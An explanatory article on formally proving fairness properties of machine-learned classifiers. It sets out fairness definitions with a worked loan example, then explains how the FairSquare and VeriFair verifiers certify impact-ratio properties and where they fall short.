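# Formal proofs of fairness for machine-learned models: what they certify and what they leave open

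## Fairness definitions and what it means to prove one

Fairness verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a trained model treats groups or individuals fairly under a stated definition. It takes its definitions from research on algorithmic fairness and its methods from program verification, which engineers have long used to show, for instance, that a program never divides by zero. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) joined the two fields by treating fairness as another property that a program either has or lacks, and several research groups have since built tools on that idea. Most of the models studied help decide who gets a job, a loan or bail.

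### Classifiers, protected groups and proxies

A classifier is a trained model that turns a person's recorded features into a decision, here usually yes or no. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, debts and years in work and return "lend" or "refuse". Training fits the model to past cases with known outcomes, so the model tends to reproduce the patterns in those cases, including unwelcome ones.

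A protected group is a group of people who share an attribute, such as sex, ethnicity or age, where law or social norms restrict discrimination based on that attribute. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note that discrimination law specifies which attributes are protected in employment, credit and housing, while in other areas the choice depends on context. They add that people who belong to two groups at once, such as Black women, can suffer discrimination that neither group suffers as a whole.

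Hiding the protected attribute from a classifier does not reliably make it fair, because other features can act as proxies that carry the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the name on a résumé as an example of a single revealing feature and browsing history as an example of a revealing combination. It measures the strength of proxies by training a second classifier to guess the protected attribute from all the other features. That classifier's score (the "AUC") is the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect recovery. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), the paper that introduced individual fairness, called the same problem "redundant encoding" and cited redlining, the refusal of services by neighbourhood, as a well-known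 case.

*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020) gives a constructed example in which a decision tree determines eligibility for health insurance from fitness and income, both of which vary with age. The tree does not use age as an input, yet it selects 18% of people above 40 and 72% of those below. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports that dropping the protected attribute in four policy settings reduced disparities somewhat in two, left them unchanged in a third, and increased them slightly in the fourth, which concerned mental health care for jail inmates. Dropping the attribute can increase disparities because a model with access to it may learn patterns that make it more accurate for the protected group.

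### The definitions, from one table

Suppose a bank's classifier has approved or rejected loan applications from 100 men and 100 women, and someone knows which applicants would repay.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, gets the loan (true positive) | 48 | 32 |
| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 12 | 8 |
| Would default, gets the loan (false positive) | 8 | 12 |
| Would default, refused (true negative) | 32 | 48 |
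| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here 56% of the men and 44% of the women. The base rate is the share that has the outcome the classifier is meant to predict. In this example, that outcome is repayment, and the base rates are 60% for men and 40% for women. Such gaps are common in real data. In a census dataset that fairness researchers often use, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, according to figures compiled by Ceccon and colleagues.

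The two remaining rates are each calculated among people with the same outcome. The true positive rate is the share of people who get a loan among those who would repay, and it is 80% for both groups (48 of 60 men and 32 of 40 women). The false positive rate is the share who get a loan among those who would default, and it is 20% for both (8 of 40 men and 12 of 60 women).

In the formulas below, D = 1 stands for a loan, Y = 1 for repayment and A for the group. Pr(D = 1 | A = women) is the probability that a woman gets a loan.

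**Demographic parity** means equal selection rates, exactly or within a tolerance ε. As a ratio (the impact ratio), it is

Pr(D = 1 | A = women) / Pr(D = 1 | A = men) ≥ 1 − ε

and as a difference,

| Pr(D = 1 | A = women) − Pr(D = 1 | A = men) | ≤ ε.

The bank's impact ratio is 0.44 / 0.56, about 0.79, and the difference is 0.12. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) takes a common threshold for the ratio, 0.8, from a guideline on hiring discrimination. The bank fails that test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same guideline as a difference of at most 0.2, which the bank passes. The two tests can give different results, especially when few people succeed. Selection rates of 1% and 2% differ by only 0.01, which passes the difference test, but their ratio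 is 0.5, which fails the ratio test. The ratio test as written is also one-sided, because the bank would pass it by lending to every woman and hardly any men. Some verifiers therefore compare the least favoured group with the most favoured, whichever those are.

**Equalized odds** means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, A = women) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, A = men), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

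The bank satisfies this exactly. Verifiers normally allow a tolerance here too, and some check only the true positive rates, a weaker condition called equal opportunity.

**Predictive parity** means that among those selected, the same share in every group turns out to have the predicted outcome:

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = women) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = men).

Of the 56 men with loans, 48 repay (86%). Of the 44 women with loans, 32 do (73%). The bank fails.

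So one set of decisions satisfies one definition and fails two, and in general the definitions cannot all hold when base rates differ. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that equalized odds is closer to the applicants' viewpoint, because it compares people who would behave alike, and that predictive parity is closer to the lender's, because the lender knows only the decision when making it. The definitions also require different data. Demographic parity requires only a record of decisions, while predictive parity requires the outcomes of people who got loans. Equalized odds also requires the outcomes of people the bank refused, which no bank observes. Even the recorded outcomes may be less accurate for one group than another. For example, credit histories that leave out informal lending understate how reliably some immigrant communities repay.

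**Individual fairness** compares persons instead of group averages. People who are alike in the relevant respects should receive alike decisions. In the original version,

| h(x) − h(x′) | ≤ L · d(x, x′), for every pair of people x and x′,

where h is the model's output, d measures how unlike two people are, and L is a constant. A strict yes-or-no classifier can hardly meet this condition if features vary continuously, since somewhere two nearly identical people fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the usual relaxation: the outputs may differ by at most a tolerance τ whenever d(x, x′) is at most ε. The counts in the table cannot settle whether the bank complies, because they contain no pairs of applicants to compare.

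In the narrowest variant, two people count as alike only if they match in everything except the protected attribute. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) object in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that a developer can satisfy this variant trivially by withholding the attribute from the classifier. The insurance tree supports their objection. Changing only a person's age never changes its decision, so it passes despite selection rates of 18% and 72%.

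### Measuring fairness and proving it

The usual way to check a group definition is to run the classifier on a test sample and compute the rates, so the result depends on who happened to be in the sample. For the bank's 200 applicants, the standard 95% confidence interval around the difference of 0.12 runs from about −0.02 to 0.26, so the counts are compatible with no disparity. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.08 to 0.16. The uncertainty is much greater for small groups. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the disparity against it becomes statistically significant.

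A proof of group fairness replaces the sample with a population model, a probability distribution over people's features that the verifier takes as given. The selection rates are then properties of the whole distribution and do not depend on which 200 people applied. Albarghouthi and colleagues used a population model because a dataset may not represent the population that matters. But the distribution may not represent that population either, since somebody had to write it down or estimate it from data. A verifier could also take the 200 applicants as the population, and its result would then be exact but apply only to them.

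Proofs of individual fairness usually don't assume any distribution of inputs. They cover every possible input within some range, so rare profiles count as much as common ones. This makes the claim stronger in one respect, because it still holds if the mix of applicants within that range changes. But a single pair of inputs that violates the definition makes the claim false, even if that pair is very unlikely to occur.

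Every proof of group fairness has the same form: *given this population model, this classifier has this property.* Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, write it as a triple borrowed from program verification,

{v ~ M}  r ← P(v)  {property},

which reads: draw a person v from the population model M, run the classifier P on v to get a decision r, and the property holds of the resulting probabilities.

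Bastani and colleagues give an example simple enough to prove by hand. The classifier offers a job to anyone who went to a top-five college or has more than five years of experience. In the population model, half the candidates are men. College rank follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10 for everyone. Years of experience also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 15 for men and 10 for women and a standard deviation of 5 for both. The property to prove is that the impact ratio is at least 0.8.

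The classifier rejects a candidate only if both conditions fail. The college condition fails with probability 0.977, and the experience condition fails with probability 0.023 for men and 0.159 for women. The population model treats rank and experience as independent within each sex, so multiplying these probabilities gives rejection rates of 0.022 for men and 0.155 for women. The selection rates are therefore 0.978 and 0.845, and their ratio is 0.86, which proves the property. The classifier never reads sex, but experience serves as a proxy for it. If the population model gave women a mean of 8 years of experience instead of 10, the ratio would drop to 0.75 and the same classifier would fail.

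Real classifiers combine many features in ways that make it impossible to find the probabilities by multiplying a few numbers together. The tools differ mainly in how they obtain these probabilities.

### What a verifier can report

A verifier may report that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the verifier could not determine either. When the property concerns every input, a violation comes with a counterexample, which is an input for which the property is false. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example. If f(x) = x, the input 0.99 is a counterexample to the claim that f(x) is at least 1 whenever x is within 0.1 of 1. For individual fairness, the counterexample is a pair of similar people who receive different decisions, which an auditor can inspect. However, *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points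 out that a traditional verifier supplies only one counterexample, which doesn't show how widespread the problem is.

A counterexample of this sort cannot disprove group fairness. If a classifier selects 40% of a minority and 70% of the majority, no single applicant demonstrates the disparity. The disproof consists of bounds on the selection probabilities, and it is less useful to someone who wants to know what went wrong.

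A verifier is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true under its assumptions. It is complete if it always reaches a correct verdict in finite time. Soundness matters more for a certificate (a positive result together with its property, its assumptions and any error probability), because an unsound verifier can certify unfair models, while an incomplete one only wastes effort. Soundness is a property of the method on paper, and the software may still contain bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) notes that when one verifier reports a proof and no other tool can refute it, the result is hard to check. That paper's remedy is to plant hidden counterexamples in test problems. A 2025 contest between neural-network verifiers adopted such a benchmark, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) warns that any "proof" reported on it probably indicates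 a bug.

Some verifiers give up strict soundness for speed. VeriFair, built by Bastani and colleagues, samples people at random from the population model until the chance of a wrong verdict falls below a limit the user sets, for example one in ten billion. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound". The error probability accounts only for random sampling from the model, not for differences between the model and any actual population.

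A complete verifier reaches a verdict in finite time, but that time can be very long, so users set a limit, and a run that reaches it times out without a verdict. Albarghouthi and colleagues proved that the bounds computed by their 2017 tool, FairSquare, converge on the exact probabilities. In their experiments, with limits of 900 seconds on each stage of the computation, it still left 7 of 39 problems undecided. For one linear classifier with six variables, it had established only that the impact ratio lay between 0.02 and 35.3 when it timed out. A timeout is not evidence for or against fairness. Similarly, VeriFair may never stop if the true ratio is exactly at the threshold.

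### The main views on such proofs

In a 2016 paper, Albarghouthi and colleagues envisage a government agency publishing a population model against which companies must check their decision programs. Bastani and colleagues accept a tiny probability of error in order to verify models of realistic size, whereas Boetius and colleagues want certainty where the stakes are high. Advocates of individual fairness want proofs that cover each person, because they think a guarantee about averages does not protect any particular individual. Other researchers consider a certificate for one fixed population too fragile, and work on certificates that tolerate change or on monitoring after deployment. The most sceptical view is that a statistical proof cannot settle whether discrimination has occurred. Mitchell and colleagues partly support this view by pointing out that a model can meet every formal criterion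 among the people it judges even when unfair policing or lending practices determined who those people were.

These views differ on which definition a proof should establish, whose population it should assume, whether the certified model is the one that makes the decisions, and what a regulator may conclude from the result.

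## The case for making companies prove fairness, and FairSquare

The most ambitious claim for fairness proofs is that organisations should have to produce them. In *FairSquare*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) imagine a future in which anyone who uses automated decisions in a sensitive area must prove that the process is fair. They wrote FairSquare to show that a computer can find such proofs. In 2016, Albarghouthi and colleagues had suggested that governing bodies might issue the population models, perhaps derived from census data.

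### What the proposal has in its favour

A regulator that can only observe a company's decisions has to wait until there are enough to compare, and by then the company may have refused many people unfairly. A proof doesn't require any applicants, so the company can run the verifier before it starts using the program, and again whenever it retrains the program or the agency revises the population model. The company is also best placed to meet a duty to prove fairness, because FairSquare has to read the decision program itself, which outsiders usually cannot get.

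A published population model would make companies' results comparable. A company that chooses its own test data can choose data on which its program looks fair. Two lenders who each report an impact ratio of 0.9 may have measured it on different people. If both had to use the agency's model, any difference between their results would come from their programs.

Albarghouthi and colleagues also leave the choice of fairness definition to others, saying that they do not want to add to that debate. FairSquare accepts properties that compare probabilities arithmetically, such as the impact ratio among all applicants or among qualified applicants only. In principle, a user could state a probabilistic form of individual fairness by running two copies of the program on two similar people and requiring that the decisions agree with high probability.

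The agency also would not have to trust the company's software. FairSquare's proof is a list of simple regions with a probability for each. Albarghouthi and colleagues point out that an outsider can recompute those probabilities and check that each region lies where it should, which is much easier than finding the regions. But the outsider needs the decision program to check the proof, so companies would have to disclose their classifiers, at least to the regulator.

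The population model is probably the hardest part to put into practice. It has to include every feature the classifier uses and describe how those features depend on one another and on the protected attribute. A census may record age, sex and education, but not scores on an employer's own aptitude test. Job applicants also differ from the general population, so an agency would need separate models for different kinds of decision, and someone would have to supply the data for them. The FairSquare experiments avoid this difficulty because their populations have only a few features, all from one census dataset.

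### Two programs and a formula

FairSquare takes two programs as input. The population program draws random numbers and returns an imaginary person, and the decision program takes that person's features and returns a decision. Both may use arithmetic, if-then statements and loops of fixed length, which are enough to express decision trees, linear classifiers and simple neural networks. For instance, a common type of neural network unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, which an if-then statement can express.

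The paper illustrates the method with a hiring rule. Its population program draws three numbers for each person:

- an ethnicity score, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10
- a college rank, with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, where a lower rank is better
- years of experience, with mean 10 and standard deviation 5.

People with an ethnicity score above 10 form the protected minority, about 16% of the population. The program adds 5 to their college rank, so they tend to come from lower-ranked colleges.

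The decision program hires anyone who went to a top-five college or whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. A graduate of the 20th-ranked college therefore needs more than 15 years of experience, and a graduate of the 30th needs more than 25. The program never reads ethnicity. The property to prove is that the minority's selection rate is more than 0.9 times the majority's.

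FairSquare joins the two programs and translates them into a logical formula. For a member of the majority who gets the job, the formula is

ethnicity ≤ 10 and (rank ≤ 5 or experience − rank > −5).

For a member of the minority, "rank" stands for the number drawn before the program adds 5, so the formula becomes

ethnicity > 10 and (rank ≤ 0 or experience − rank > 0).

These formulas contain no probabilities. They only state which combinations of the three random numbers lead to a hire.

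### Probability as weighted volume

Three numbers define a point in three-dimensional space, so each imaginary person is a point and each formula describes a region. The probability that a person belongs to the majority and gets the job is the volume of the first region, with each part weighted by how common such people are:

Pr(hired and majority) = ∫ p(ethnicity) · p(rank) · p(experience), taken over the region,

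where each p is the density of the corresponding normal distribution. Dividing by the probability of belonging to the majority gives the selection rate.

The condition on experience minus rank gives the region a slanted face, and in general there is no systematic way to compute the integral over such a region exactly. The calculation is easy for a box, a region where each number lies between fixed limits, because the draws are independent and the probability of the box is the product of the probabilities of its sides. In the majority, for example, the chance of a rank between 5 and 15 is 0.136 and the chance of more than 10 years of experience is 0.5, so the chance of both is 0.068. FairSquare therefore fills the region with non-overlapping boxes and adds up their probabilities.

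FairSquare finds the boxes with an SMT solver, a general-purpose program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The unknowns are the box's lower and upper limits, and the main condition is that *every* point between them satisfies the formula. This kind of condition is hard to handle directly, so FairSquare first uses quantifier elimination to rewrite it in an equivalent form without the "every". In the paper's example, a box fits inside the region where x ≥ y and y ≥ 0 exactly when its smallest y is at least 0 and its smallest x is at least its largest y. After finding a box, FairSquare adds a condition that later boxes must not overlap with it, and searches again.

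Without further guidance, the solver might keep returning boxes that are tiny or contain hardly any of the population. FairSquare prevents this in two ways. First, it approximates each bell curve with a five-step staircase, which is simple enough to include in the solver's conditions, and requires each side of the box to cover at least a certain share of the staircase. When no such box remains, it lowers the requirement. Second, it stretches each box as far as possible in every direction before counting it. In the paper's tests on a decision tree and a linear classifier, runs without either technique made hardly any progress. After 30 rounds, their lower bounds on the impact ratio were still below 0.01 and their upper bounds above 4.

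### Bounds that close in

The total probability of the boxes inside the "hired" region is a lower bound on the selection rate, because the region contains all of those boxes. FairSquare also searches for boxes inside the "refused" region. Subtracting their total probability from 1 gives an upper bound, and each new box in either region brings the two bounds closer together.

Six boxes are enough to show how this works for the hiring rule. Within one group only rank and experience matter, so the boxes are rectangles. FairSquare would choose different boxes, but the arithmetic would be the same. The college ranks include the 5 places added for the minority.

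| College rank | Years of experience | Decision | Share of majority | Share of minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or better | any | hired | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| 5 to 15 | more than 10 | hired | 0.068 | 0.030 |
| 15 to 20 | more than 15 | hired | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| above 25 | 20 or fewer | refused | 0.489 | 0.676 |
| 15 to 25 | 10 or fewer | refused | 0.171 | 0.121 |
| 10 to 15 | 5 or fewer | refused | 0.015 | 0.007 |

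The three "hired" boxes contain about 11% of the majority and the three "refused" boxes about 67%, so the majority's selection rate lies between 0.11 and 0.33. The minority's lies between 0.05 and 0.20. The impact ratio is smallest, at 0.16, if the minority's rate is at its lower bound and the majority's is at its upper bound, and largest, at 1.7, in the opposite case. The threshold of 0.9 falls between these values, so there is no verdict yet and the search continues.

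FairSquare can stop well before it has computed the exact rates. Suppose further boxes show that the majority's rate is at least 0.14 and the minority's at most 0.12. The ratio is then at most 0.86, which disproves the property. If the lower bound on the ratio had risen above 0.9 instead, FairSquare would have proved the property.

### The hiring rule, worked exactly

This example is simple enough to check without boxes, because the difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal. In the majority, experience minus rank has a mean of 10 − 25 = −15 and a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2. It exceeds −5 with probability 0.186. In the minority, the mean is −20 and the probability is 0.090. The top-five clause hardly changes these figures, since nearly everyone from a top-five college already meets the other condition. The selection rates are therefore about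 0.19 and 0.09, for an impact ratio of about 0.48. The rule is far from satisfying the property, although it does not use ethnicity.

Albarghouthi and colleagues attribute the disparity to the importance of college rank, so they change the rule to give experience more weight. The new rule multiplies years of experience by five before subtracting the rank, and keeps the cut-off at −5. The new score has a mean of 25 for the majority and 20 for the minority, with a standard deviation of about 26.9 for both. The selection rates become 0.868 and 0.824, a ratio of 0.95. FairSquare proves that the new rule satisfies the fairness property.

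However, the new rule hires more than 80% of each group. It hires about 86% of all applicants, up from about 17% under the old rule, because it multiplies experience by five without moving the cut-off. A graduate of the 30th-ranked college now needs more than 5 years of experience instead of more than 25. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies could not use such a rule.

Suppose the employer keeps the new weights but raises the cut-off from −5 to about 51, so that it hires 17% of applicants, as before. The selection rates are then about 0.18 and 0.13, and their ratio of 0.71 fails the test. So giving experience more weight accounts for only part of the improvement, and the rest comes from hiring nearly everyone. When both selection rates are high, their ratio is close to 1 even if the refusal rates are quite unequal. Under the new rule, with its cut-off of −5, the employer refuses 13%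 of the majority and 18% of the minority, so a minority applicant is about a third more likely to be turned down.

The change is meant as an illustration, not as hiring advice, and FairSquare's verdict on it is correct. But the certificate covers only the ratio, not how many people the rule hires or whether they can do the job. This population model has no feature for job performance, so it can't be used to assess ability. A company required to prove fairness could meet the requirement in the same way, by loosening a rule until the ratio passes. A regulator would probably want to see the selection rates as well as the verdict.

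### Why the method is sound, and why it is slow

FairSquare is sound because it counts only boxes that lie entirely inside the region and never counts the same people twice. Its total therefore cannot exceed the true probability, however few or badly chosen the boxes are. The staircase curves affect only which boxes it chooses, since it computes each box's probability from the actual distribution. Rounding errors could still invalidate the proof, so FairSquare uses exact fractions and rounds down where it has to approximate a value of the normal distribution. Because its bounds converge, it would reach a verdict on any problem given unlimited time, unless the ratio exactly equals the threshold.

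In practice the time can be very long, partly because the problem is hard. Even without the weights, computing the volume of a region with flat sides is "#P-hard", which means that a fast general method for it would also quickly solve a large class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly now.

Using boxes adds to the difficulty. A decision tree that compares one feature at a time with a fixed number already divides people into boxes, so a few boxes may cover everything. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, which produces a slanted boundary. No finite number of boxes completely fills the space beside that boundary, so FairSquare has to approximate the slope with smaller and smaller boxes. Slanted boundaries also occur in neural networks and in population models that relate two features by an inequality.

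Quantifier elimination is another bottleneck because it has to finish before the search for boxes can begin, and it becomes very slow for programs with many paths. Albarghouthi and colleagues tried FairSquare on three programs from earlier research, each with thousands of paths. Quantifier elimination did not finish within two hours for any of them, although an older tool that examines the most likely paths first had computed probabilities for all three in that time.

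### The 39 test problems

The authors tested FairSquare on 13 programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used a standard machine-learning package to train four decision trees, four linear classifiers called support vector machines, and three neural networks on census data. The other two programs were versions of one tree and one support vector machine that they altered to favour women.

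They combined each program with three population models based on the same data. In the first, all features are independent. The second is a Bayesian network, in which the distribution of some features depends on the values of others. The third adds the condition that nobody has more years of education than years of age. This gave 39 problems. In each, the property to verify was that the rate of "high income" predictions for women is more than 0.85 times the rate for men, a tolerance of 0.15. Quantifier elimination and the search were each limited to 900 seconds.

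FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems:

| Type of program | Problems | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Support vector machines | 15 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Neural networks | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| All programs | 39 | 21 | 11 | 7 |

The paper's results table and totals count the largest tree as unfair under the second population model, as do the figures above, but one sentence in the paper calls it undecided.

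The authors ran the same problems on two earlier program-analysis tools that also give exact guarantees, and FairSquare did clearly better. Under the second population model, FairSquare solved 11 of 13 problems and the other tools solved 3 each. Under the third, the other tools solved none.

FairSquare took less than two seconds on the smallest tree with independent features and nearly 12 minutes on the largest under the third population model. The networks were tiny, with at most three inputs and two hidden units (the units between input and output), yet one with a single hidden unit took almost eight minutes under the second population model. FairSquare never reached a verdict on the network with three inputs. When time ran out in the test with independent features, it had established only that the impact ratio lay between 0.03 and about 675.

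The 21 proofs of fairness are less impressive than they sound, because eleven of them used the population model with independent features. In that model, nothing else about a person depends on sex, so a program that ignores sex is bound to pass. The paper includes the model as a baseline, and several programs that passed under it failed under the other two models.

Of the ten remaining proofs, four concern the altered programs. The altered tree has a 15% chance of reversing a low-income prediction for a woman, and the altered support vector machine has a more lenient cut-off for women. Both passed under every population model, though accuracy fell slightly, from 79% to 76% for the tree and from 79% to 78% for the support vector machine. But they passed because they treat men and women differently. A verifier that compared pairs of people who differ only in sex would reject the support vector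 machine, because some men would receive a different decision if they were women.

Another four proofs concern the two smaller networks, which predicted income correctly for only 65% and 67% of the people in the training data. According to the census figures that Ceccon and colleagues compiled, a program that always predicted a low income would be right at least 69% of the time. The experiments therefore show that FairSquare can produce a proof for a neural network, but not that it can do so for one accurate enough to be useful.

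### Larger models since 2017

Later tests confirmed that FairSquare does not scale to larger networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) compared it with a newer method on a set of feed-forward networks, in which information passes from input to output without loops. FairSquare timed out on all of them, while the newer method took less than a second for each. FairSquare also could not analyse the study's recurrent networks, which classify text by processing it in a loop.

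Boetius and colleagues kept the bounds that close in but replaced the solver with a method that takes much less computation. Their program starts with one box containing all possible inputs and computes a range certain to contain the network's output for every input in the box. If the whole range means "yes", the box counts towards the lower bound, and if it all means "no", the box reduces the upper bound. Otherwise the program cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half. It can process many boxes at once and never has to solve a logical formula.

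On FairSquare's neural-network problems, this program solved four more than FairSquare within 15 minutes. On the problems both solved, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare, and its longest was 17 seconds, compared with 657. These runs used an ordinary desktop computer with a ten-year-old processor. Unlike FairSquare, the newer program does not yet account for rounding errors. Boetius and colleagues also noticed that FairSquare's population models include people with negative ages, and that some of the networks turn out to be unfair when ages and other values are realistic.

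To find the limits of their method, they built a harder set of problems from more recent US census data, with between one and eight inputs. The method solved the seven-input problem in less than 30 minutes but took more than an hour on the eight-input one. The number of inputs seems to affect the running time more than the size of the network does. Four inputs allow 38,000 combinations of values, whereas eight allow 2.4 billion. With four inputs, the running time hardly changed even for a network with 10,000 units, although they caution that the larger networks may not have learned anything more complicated than the small ones. A classifier that reads a full job application or credit file may have many more than eight inputs.

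In their 2026 survey, Vidal and Ferry still describe limits on model size as typical of methods that produce formal certificates. *Fairness Verification* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, makes the same criticism of FairSquare's approach, notes that neural networks now have billions of parameters, and recommends random sampling instead. Bastani and colleagues had already tried random sampling to gain speed, using VeriFair on the same 39 problems.

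## Proofs by sampling, from VeriFair to language models

VeriFair avoids FairSquare's scaling problem by not analysing the inside of the classifier. It draws simulated people from the population model, runs the classifier on each and counts the favourable decisions. In return, Bastani and colleagues accept a small probability of a wrong verdict, which is 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion, in most of their experiments. They compare this with the chance of winning the Powerball lottery, which is about 3 in a billion, or 30 times as high.

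VeriFair treats the classifier as a black box, which it can run but not inspect. Its running time therefore depends on how long the classifier takes to reach a decision and how many decisions the tool needs, not on the number of paths through the program or the shape of its boundaries. An auditor could also use VeriFair without seeing the company's program, as long as the company let the auditor submit cases to it. But VeriFair produces no list of boxes for an outsider to check, so anyone who doubts the verdict has to repeat the sampling with new random numbers.

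### From samples to a verdict

To test an impact ratio, VeriFair repeats four steps:

1. Draw a person from each group and run the classifier on both.
2. Update each group's selection rate and calculate its margin of error.
3. Combine the two margins into a margin for the ratio.
4. Stop if the whole range for the ratio lies on one side of the threshold. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

After n people from a group, the margin on that group's selection rate is

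ε = √( [0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)] / n ),

where δ is the probability allowed for the true rate to lie outside the margin. With two groups, each gets half of the total error probability that the user has chosen. If the estimated selection rates are w for women and m for men, the ratio is w/m with a margin of

ε/m + ε(w + ε) / (m(m − ε)).

The table shows how the range narrows for the hiring rule that Bastani and colleagues use as an example, which selects women at a rate of 0.845 and men at a rate of 0.978. The threshold is 0.8 and the total error probability is 10⁻¹⁰. For simplicity, the table assumes that the sampled rates equal the true ones.

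| People drawn from each sex | Margin on each selection rate | Range for the impact ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.132 | 0.57 to 1.16 | none yet |
| 5,000 | 0.059 | 0.74 to 0.98 | none yet |
| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.81 to 0.92 | fair |

VeriFair would stop at about 17,000 people of each sex, when the lower end of the range passes 0.8. If the user accepted a 1 in 20 chance of error instead of 1 in ten billion, it would stop at about 6,000. The stricter limit requires only about three times as many people because the error probability enters the formula only through a logarithm. A ratio close to the threshold increases the number much more. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the distance between the ratio and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

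### Why an ordinary margin of error fails

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula for the margin. For n samples, the probability that an estimated rate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). But this holds only if n is fixed in advance, and a verifier has no good way to choose n, because the number it needs depends on the ratio being estimated. If n is too small, the run ends without a verdict, and sampling more people after seeing the result invalidates the stated error probability.

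It does so because every look at the data is another chance for an unlucky run of samples to push the estimate outside its margin. A tool that stops at the first clear result may stop during such a run. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, showed this with 1,000 random walks, each like a running tally of fair coin tosses. They used an ordinary bound that a walk has at most a 5% chance of exceeding at any one step chosen beforehand, but about 25% of the walks crossed it within 100,000 steps. They also proved that every such walk eventually crosses it.

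VeriFair's formula comes from Zhao and colleagues' remedy, an adaptive concentration inequality, which is a bound that stays valid whatever rule decides when to stop. None of the 1,000 walks crossed this bound. It differs in the first term under the square root, which grows slowly with n, from 2.6 at a thousand samples to 3.0 at a million. In the hiring example, the adaptive bound requires about 45% more people than Hoeffding's inequality would if the right number were known from the start. The bound doesn't seem much wider than it needs to be. When Zhao and colleagues halved it, their test finished about four times as fast but no longer kept its errors below the promised 5%.

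An older sequential test, published by Abraham Wald in 1945, also keeps drawing samples until the answer is clear. However, Bastani and colleagues point out that it needs a gap between the two hypotheses. For example, it can distinguish a rate of at least 0.85 from one of at most 0.8, but cannot tell whether a rate is above or below 0.8. More recently, Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) derived a bound that remains valid however often the results are checked and improves on those built from Hoeffding's inequality and its relatives. A verifier that used it would probably stop sooner.

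### FairSquare's problems, solved by sampling

VeriFair reached a verdict on all 39 problems from the FairSquare experiments, taking at most 200 seconds on each, with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰. In the same comparison, FairSquare exceeded its 900-second limit on four problems. The two tools agreed wherever both gave an answer, and VeriFair's verdicts were correct in all ten repeated runs. VeriFair also found the three-input neural network fair under all three population models, in 6, 88 and 111 seconds. FairSquare had failed to resolve that network in its original experiments.

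FairSquare was faster on nine problems, eight of which used the population model with independent features. The most lopsided case was a decision tree with 14 nodes, which took FairSquare 4 seconds and VeriFair 120. VeriFair needed 366,000 simulated people for that tree, compared with fewer than 50,000 for most of the other problems, presumably because the tree's impact ratio is close to the threshold of 0.85. VeriFair also spent much of the time running slow Python code. When Bastani and colleagues rewrote the problem in C++, VeriFair solved it in 0.4 seconds.

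These runs also discarded about four out of five samples. To sample people who meet a condition, such as belonging to a certain group, VeriFair draws people from the whole population and discards those who don't meet it. For a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population, it would discard about 999 people for each one it kept. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that rare conditions are a limitation, though they expect protected groups to be large enough. Groups of people who belong to several minorities at once may be too small.

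They also tested three of the programs against a causal definition of fairness, which allows sex to influence the decision only through education. All three passed within nine seconds, including a tree and a support vector machine that fail on the impact ratio under the same population model. The causal test limits the difference between the two rates, which can be small even when their ratio is low, so passing it doesn't show that education explains the whole disparity.

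### The drawing classifier

The FairSquare programs are too small to show how far sampling can scale, so Bastani and colleagues also tested a neural network that decides whether a sketch shows a dog. It was trained on 70,000 sketches of 345 kinds of object, of which 0.3% were dogs. The majority group was people in the United States, who drew 44% of the training sketches, and the minority was everyone else. They tested for equal opportunity, which required the network to recognise dogs drawn outside the United States at a rate at least 0.85 times its rate for dogs drawn in the United States.

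The population model also consisted of neural networks. One generated dog sketches like those from America, and another generated dog sketches like those from other countries. These networks and the classifier together have more than 16 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas the largest network in the FairSquare problems has 37. VeriFair reached a verdict with 28,000 samples in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. With an error probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, it needed half as many samples and half the time.

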